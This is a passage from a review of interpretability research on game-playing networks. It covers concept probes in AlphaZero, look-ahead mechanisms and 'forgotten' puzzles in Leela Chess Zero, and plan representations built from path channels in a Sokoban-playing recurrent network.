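The agent did worst with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter which player fills them. At the end of training, it still filled them in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes were also weaker on these concepts. This is probably because AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, and a wasted move in a won game does not reduce that reward.

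These results show that decodability and use develop together, but not that one causes the other. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake there. In the tests of connecting patterns, the opponent was always about to complete a winning chain, so an agent might have passed simply by blocking chains in general.

### How search shapes the policy

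Search can influence the network because AlphaZero trains its policy head to match the search's visit counts. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a preference added to the search ends up in the weights of small agents that played Gomoku (five in a row) and Go. Hand-written rules identified urgent moves, such as blocking a row of four or rescuing stones from capture. The soft version of the rules made the search more likely to explore these moves, and the forced version, where it applied, restricted the search to them. The rules affected only the first move of each search and were not part of the network's input or loss.

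Li and colleagues trained three networks from each set of random initial weights: one without the rules, one with the soft version and one with the forced version. They then switched the rules off and tested how often each agent, still using a short ordinary search, found a necessary defensive move.

| Rules during training | Gomoku, rules off in test | Go, rules off in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 0.6% |
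| Soft | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Forced | 26.3% | 33.8% |

Since the test conditions were identical, the gains must come from the weights. The rules could have produced them in two ways. The rules send more visits to urgent moves, so the policy head learns to give those moves a higher probability. They also change which moves the agent plays, and therefore which positions it later trains on. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. However, the soft rules taught the defensive moves about as well as the forced rules did, so removing the alternatives was unnecessary.

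Most of the defensive skill nevertheless stayed outside the network. With the forced rules switched on, even agents trained without them defended almost perfectly, as the rules were designed to ensure. The defensive skill that the network learned also transferred poorly to new shapes. In one Gomoku run, the agent trained with forced rules found 47 of 271 defences of familiar kinds, and the agent trained without them found none. On 1,500 positions with new shapes, they found 67 and 48 respectively. The network seems to have learned particular patterns more than a general rule. However, these were weak players, and the Go agents had trained on only about 1,300 games, so the proportions may be very different in a full AlphaZero.

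### Concepts in shuffled chess

A network's chess concepts may also depend on familiar patterns. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Their network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search, learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than self-play, so the results may not carry over to AlphaZero.

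Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six strategic concepts on positions from ordinary chess and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. For knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), the accuracy of one type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Across all six concepts and three types of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The 10–20% drop given in the paper's summary is larger than its detailed results show.

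They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes, like the network, were trained on ordinary chess, and they may have learned features that correlate with a concept only in ordinary chess, which would partly explain the result.

They also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, and called the later representations "alien". McGrath and colleagues' falling curves suggest a less dramatic explanation, that the network uses a concept early on and then no longer needs it in that form. A small neural network probe showed the same decline, which counts somewhat against the idea that the information was merely encoded non-linearly in later layers, though this probe was the least accurate of the three overall.

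### Looking for concepts that humans lack

All these studies start from concepts people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions where the final version of AlphaZero preferred a different move from an earlier version that was 75 Elo points weaker. The final version's choices in these positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

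For each position, they ran the search and compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with clearly worse lines that it had also explored. They assumed that some concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. They then looked for the sparsest direction that separates the lines:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot h_t^{+} \ge v\cdot h_t^{-} \;\text{ for every } t \le T$$

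Here $h_t^{+}$ and $h_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and into a worse one, respectively. If the chosen line keeps gaining space and the others don't, a direction that tracks space will satisfy the condition. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum margin. Comparing the chosen line with more bad lines that branch off at later moves narrows down the possible directions.

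The method was tested on labelled strategic themes. Steering AlphaZero with the resulting vectors could help it solve more puzzles on the same theme.

Many of the vectors found in AlphaZero's own games described familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them:

1. They collected positions that exemplified each concept and picked an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint as the student, one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves there. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the others. As a control, another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
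2. They recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if its vector was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Passing the second filter is weak evidence that a concept is new to humans. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares the kinds of positions that arise in the games, not what the players understood.

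Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments contained no faulty reasoning. The last column shows the likely numbers of puzzles, inferred from the anonymous percentages in the paper.

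| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Likely number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, but their total rose only from 13 to 24 out of 52 puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. The puzzles before and after study were different, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose without learning any particular concept. A group that studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

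The players' comments suggest what they might have learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated the bishop, because the advanced pawn would later leave Black's king exposed. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that humans also provoke weaknesses in this way, but the link to a queen sacrifice several moves later seemed new. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

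Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of chess understanding. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent a chance to make a mistake.

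## Look-ahead in the Leela Chess Zero network

The probes on AlphaZero showed that a mate threat can be decoded from its activations, but they did not show whether the network uses such information to choose a move. The most detailed attempt to find out used the network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, with search switched off.

### One token per square

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Leela's network does the same with the 64 squares of the board, giving each a vector of 768 numbers that 15 layers update in turn. Jenner and colleagues put the network's size at about 109 million weights, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives about 95 million.

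Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every square, a head computes how much information to take from each of the 64 squares, so its attention pattern is a 64 × 64 table with 4,096 entries. For instance, the entry for g6 and h4 sets how strongly information stored on h4 flows into g6. A small feed-forward network then processes each square separately.

The policy head scores a move from just two vectors, those of the square the piece leaves (the source, $s$) and the square it lands on (the target, $t$):

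$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = f_{\text{source}}(h_s)^\top f_{\text{target}}(h_t)$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final vectors of the two squares, and both functions are small networks. By the last layer, everything that affects the score of a knight move to g6 must therefore be in the vector for g6 or for the square the knight comes from. Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds earlier in the network for moves further ahead. If the network's choice of move depends on a later rook move to h4, the vector for h4 should contain information about that later move. Researchers can then test for look-ahead by examining specific squares, without first having to understand the whole network.

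Unlike AlphaZero's network, which learned from its own searches, this network learned to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. It normally receives the previous seven positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to ignore the earlier positions because they wanted to alter the current one, and an altered position has no history.

### Choosing the positions

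Many good chess moves need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues searched for positions where it was likely to matter. They began with about 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

They then filtered the puzzles using a far weaker network with only 390,000 weights. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. The weak network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total.

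Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each position. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes, each of which added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved another piece to an empty square. They kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log-odds by no more than 0.2. From these, they picked the change that least affected the weak network's preferences overall.

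This selection helps the experiments find whatever allows Leela to outperform the weak network, but they cannot show how often Leela relies on look-ahead. In a post about the work, Jenner and colleagues report that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles.

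### Three kinds of evidence

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from the corrupted position, one square and one layer at a time.

In early layers, the altered square mattered most; in the example this is h6, on the file where the rook gives mate. In the last layers, the target of the first move, g6, mattered most, as expected from the design of the policy head. In between, the target of the third move, h4, became important. At layer 10, patching the third move's target lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because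 it was usually obvious, or because removing the best reply does not make the first move worse.

The information on h4 must reach g6 to affect the choice of the first move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Zeroing this entry lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a probability from 50% to below 18%. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, so this head cannot be the only route. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing the single entry, but it had a larger effect when the first two moves landed on different squares.

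Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they would block all information the rook heads move out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network can then still represent the rook's move, but it has trouble using what a rook on h4 would attack. They ran this test on puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still had consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. These heads are probably only part of the mechanism. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* has since followed sparse pathways through Leela.

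The third kind of evidence is a probe with the same structure as an attention head. Given the first move's target $t_1$, it predicts the third move's target $t_3$ by scoring every square $y$ against $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. (The original formula also includes a constant, which cancels out.) The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two squares' vectors. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, against 15% on a random network. Jenner and colleagues note that the selection makes such accuracy possible, because the largely forced lines usually left one sensible third move to predict.

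### Look-ahead or familiar patterns

A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that all of this could come from recognising patterns that span several moves. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when Black's king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it might learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt its performance too. Pattern recognition and look-ahead would give different results in positions unlike those in training. A network whose training never included the bishop's defence would miss it if it relies on patterns, but could find it if it follows the line and checks whether the final position is mate.

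Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A network could learn a rule for these exact squares, for every rook mate along the h-file, or for rook mates in general, and each step makes the rule more like an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed out that the same attention heads are active across a wide range of positions, which is harder to explain if the network stores thousands of unrelated patterns. Still, the experiments cannot show how well the mechanism would handle a combination of moves that is new to the network.

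Cruz tested whether the same components also handle moves further ahead, using puzzles with lines of five and seven moves, sorted by which moves landed on the same square. For the third move, patching had the strongest effect when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the example above. The effect was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the third move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. Effects for the fifth move followed the same order relative to the two moves before it. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's target square back to the first move's, and in some puzzles to the third move's.

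So the head seems to respond to the relationship between successive moves, wherever they fall in the line. This is evidence for a reusable mechanism, although a few types of puzzle didn't fit. The mechanism also varies with the position. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, played a similar role in longer lines that did not.

Cruz writes in the summary that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead. This counts each player's turn as a move, so the seventh is the player's fourth, including the one about to be played. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, since patching its target square had a small effect and probes for it did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Probes could often decode the opponent's moves too, although patching their squares had little effect unless one of the player's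 moves used the same square.

### How play changes from layer to layer

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles for which an intermediate layer has the right answer but the final output is wrong.

The researchers found these by adapting the logit lens. Leela rescales each square's vector after every attention and feed-forward step, so they could not send a middle layer's vectors directly to the policy head. Instead, they zeroed out everything that later layers would have added, kept most of the rescaling, and sent the resulting 64 vectors through the policy head. This gave them a chess player for every layer. They ran a tournament between these players and also entered them as bots on Lichess.

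| Where the move is read | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

The last three layers account for about 60% of the gain in tournament Elo. Some of this may be due to the lens, which is less reliable for earlier layers. When the lens shows a weak move at layer 8, the network may already have found a better one.

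The preferred move can change several times between the early layers and the final output. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight. The first few layers mostly favour captures, layer 9 gives 49% probability to a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 gives 52% to a rook move. The knight sacrifice reaches 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could complete the winning line if someone else started it.

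In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook. The move's probability is 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, which assigns a higher probability to a safe rook check. When the researchers gave the network the positions after each of these moves, its value head estimated the chance of winning at 97.9% after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the check. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

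Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. The first figure partly reflects the filters, which favour sacrifices. In a set of 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

An intermediate layer might also produce the right move by luck, since most of the correct moves are checks or captures, which the earlier layers tend to favour. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the same entry in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

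In one forgotten puzzle, a mate in two, the network gives the correct first move a probability of only 5.8%. Setting the single attention entry to zero lowers this to 1.0%. The odds fall about sixfold, from about 0.062 to about 0.010. This is a drop of 1.79 in log-odds (from the unrounded figures), as large as a fall in probability from 60% to 20%. Much of the little support that the correct move still had therefore depended on information from the third move's target square.

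Luck could still explain some of the puzzles. The researchers also tested forgotten puzzles where patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, other routes or simpler cues were enough to keep it there.

### What overrides the correct move

The change often comes very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still on top after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step remains to displace it. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from Stockfish 8 for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves change the concept on average:

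$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s'_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer assigns to move $m$, and $s'_m$ is the position after that move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Next they steered the network against these preferences. They calculated the average direction $g$ in which a layer's activations would have to change to increase a concept's score in the final output, using positions from ordinary games, and added a multiple of it:

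$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The bar denotes the average length of the layer's activations. The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Among the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped far less.

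The result shows that less concern for safety leads to the correct move in most of these positions. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovers a solution the network had already found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to recover. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks much more often than ordinary games do, so any push towards aggressive play should help. The push was also large, at half the average length of the activations. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how the network implements the preference for safety.

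The researchers tested whether training had taught the network to prefer the safe move, since its policy head learned to match the visit counts of a tree search, not to solve puzzles. They ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training target would therefore almost always have favoured the correct move if these positions had come up in training. In 77.5% of cases, the output of layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was.

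The last layer therefore makes the policy worse on these positions, even by the standard of its own training objective. But it also reduces the search that the full engine needs on puzzles the network already solves, while increasing it on the forgotten ones. Caution probably helps in most games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. Four other Leela networks also forget solutions, but the researchers traced the causes in only one network.

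### Skill as an input

The jump in strength over Leela's last layers raises the question of whether stronger play requires deeper computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied this question using Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a chess rating as an input, so Litman could vary its skill without changing its weights. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, measured the effect on a move's logit, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of the effect.

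As the input rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network for forks of a king and queen. It also moved deeper for ordinary moves and even blunders, but by less. If the shift reflected longer look-ahead, it should be greater for longer mates, but it was similar for mates in one, two and three. Because Maia-3 learned to predict what people of a given rating would play, the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained to win.

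### Comparing lines of play

A network can look ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues point out in their post that it could follow a single promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a safe move without comparing that move with any alternative. A test for search therefore needs positions where two lines compete.

From more than four million puzzles, Cruz found 609 in which the network gave a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves and at least 70% to each continuation. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. Attention head L12H12 also appeared to carry information back along each line separately. These results are good evidence that the network represents two continuations at once and that both affect its choice.

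Even so, the network could shift between the lines without comparing their outcomes. The policy head's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. If each score reflected how good the resulting position is, choosing the highest score would select the best line, and the network would be doing a very small search. Cruz's experiment doesn't test whether the scores reflect this, and Cruz says the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching. The published charts cover only four types of puzzle, with 36 to 111 examples of each.

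The forgotten puzzles are evidence against any reliable internal search. In 45.6% of them the winning line ends in checkmate, and a network that compared final positions should not choose a quiet move over a forced mate. The value head nearly always rates the better position higher once the move has been played, but the policy head, unlike the tree search outside the network, does not use that judgement when choosing a move. The evidence so far supports look-ahead along one line, and in some positions along two, but does not show that the network picks a move by comparing the outcomes of those lines. Networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban allow a more direct test, because researchers can watch a plan change over several steps of computation.

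## Planning inside a Sokoban-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Each level in Boxoban, DeepMind's public collection, has four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area, and a typical solution takes about 30 moves. A Sokoban plan consists mostly of routes on the grid, so researchers can look for it square by square and draw what they find on the board.

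### The DRC agent and its behaviour

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent that this research examines, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board, and small convolutional filters update each square's numbers using those of its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all three of them three times before every move. Researchers call each run a tick.

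Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights, a little over 1% of the size of Leela's network. The training was model-free, and unlike MuZero, the network has no component built to model its environment. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step.

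Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion training steps, their agent, the DRC, solved 99% of unseen levels, while I2A, an agent built to simulate the future with a learned model, solved 84%. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, the DRC's solve rate fell by only 3.5%. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. These results don't establish what happens inside the network, because a large convolutional network without memory reached 96%, and waiting might help any network that needs time to pass information across the board.

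In the 2024 paper, six such "thinking steps" raised the solve rate by 4.7%. On levels that the network solved only with the thinking steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

The trained network sometimes takes extra time without being forced to, walking in a circle and losing 0.1 points per step before pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original course for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels. In versions trained with the option of standing still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced much of the walking. Training therefore seems to have favoured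 the delay itself. However, a probe could barely detect whether the agent was in a cycle, so the network may not represent pacing as such.

### A plan written on the squares

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the memory of a DRC(3,3) that they had trained themselves. They guessed that the network might represent two concepts for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which side it will do so next.
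- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the level ended.

For each layer and concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers that the layer holds for a single square. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which penalises both missed and false predictions and gives all five values equal weight. The probes did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw board. Expanding the input to the 3 × 3 block of squares around each square improved the baseline probes a lot but the network's probes very little. The network evidently stores information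 about what will happen on a square in the numbers it holds for that square.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected lines from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the predictions became steadily more accurate. The lines grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from squares it needed to reach. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced that plan. Such changes are evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, as the definition of planning requires, but they come from selected examples in hand-made levels.

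Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used similar probes to connect the plan to pacing. On hard levels, the F1 score of the predicted box moves was 51% when a pacing cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

### Forcing the agent to take the long way

To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, half for the agent's own path and half for the path of a box. They then steered the network with vectors that the probes had learned. They added the vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares along the short route, and the vector for an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

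| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success varied widely between sets. The third layer gave the clearest result for boxes. After a successful intervention, the probes often showed a new plan along the long route, so the agent had not merely been driven off the short route.

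Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a plan from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given five steps to think. This fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

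Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked. The agents were not given the original paper or web access. On average they reached 8.33 of 11 findings, but they missed the discovery that plans grow from both ends. This is a weak replication because Chung worked on both papers and the language models may have seen the original in training.

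### Path channels

Probes combine many channels, so they can find a plan without showing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand, 32 in each layer, and found that many hold the plan directly. A "box down" channel, for example, is active on exactly the squares from which the agent will later push a box down.

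They classed 59 channels as path channels: 20 for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that mix directions. The other 37 mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning. To test this classification, they erased a group's memory at every step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board, so that the channels lost only the information stored from earlier steps.

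| Channels whose memory was erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row rules out the possibility that path channels matter more only because there are more of them.

The researchers then edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes.

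| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box moves, through the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent moves, through the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are unsurprising, because those channels are just before the output. For box moves, the channels beat the probe by less than four points, which is within the margins of error, but the gain for agent moves is much larger. Both probe figures are also best cases, because they count a success if any of the three alternative directions works. When the 2024 paper counted every direction separately, the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time and the agent probe 7.1%.

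### How the network builds a route

Imagine a block of nine squares on an open floor, with a box in the top-left square and a target in the bottom-right. One finished plan would look like this, where each word names the active path channel:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | down (box) | – | – |
| **Middle** | down | – | – |
| **Bottom** | right | right | target |

The network starts its plan from both the box and the target. The layers that process the board activate "down" and "right" on the box's square, since the box could go either way. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, because a push from either square would put the box on the target.

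The convolutional filters, or kernels, between path channels then extend the plan. Some shift activity one square in the direction of the channel, so "down" on the box's square activates "down" on the square below. Others work backward, so "right" beside the target activates "right" one square further left. A third kind lets a route turn by passing activity from one channel to another, such as from "down" to "right". The turning kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. These kernels encode where a push moves a box, and in that sense the model-free network has learned part of a model of its world.

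In the example, two routes now connect the box to the target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. They conflict on the box's square, where the agent can push the box in only one direction. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, while each one reinforces itself. If "down" is slightly stronger, it suppresses "right", and the route that starts with "right" fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two directions to zero in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

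If the bottom-left square is a wall, the network gives it a negative activation in the path channels, which stops "down" from extending further. The kernels that spread positive values along a route also spread negative ones, so the dead end weakens "down" on the middle square and then on the box's square, where "right" becomes the stronger move. In a 20 × 20 level, the researchers saw the network abandon a dead end in this way. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept a plan that ran through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was disappearing next to a negative square. Reversing the sign preserved that part in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for those that hold imminent ones, where negative values also have other functions.

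The network needs both short-term and long-term channels because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push without taking part in the competition between directions. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the inhibition ends and the later push moves into a short-term channel. The agent's path channels copy the box routes, shifted to where the agent must stand, and other channels pick out the move on the agent's current square.

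This account also allowed the researchers to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, activity fades as a route gets longer, and the two ends never meet. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results show the network stuck in a loop at that setting. (The output layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so a small probe had to choose the moves.)

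Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had between 28 and 36 plan channels by an automatic count, compared with 38 in the original. All had similar extension kernels, and most had the same competition between directions. The solution therefore seems typical of this architecture on this game. A plan representation, at least, does not depend on recurrence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could also read future box moves from a network without memory, which worked out its plan from scratch at every step.

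### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues say the process resembles a parallel search from both ends. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the stricter sense of choosing between plans by their predicted value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The critic's overall estimate was easy to read from averages over the whole board, probably because it reflects how many squares the agent still has to cross. If so, the estimate summarizes a plan the network has already formed. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little to do with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

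The path channels weaken that denial, because alternative routes exist side by side and a mechanism chooses between them. In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q function, an estimate of how good each action is in each state. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

But one of their experiments shows that a route's strength has little to do with its value. They started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. Each step lowers the score, so the shorter route was better. The network chose the longer one, whose activity was stronger when it arrived. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, short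 routes usually win because they connect first.

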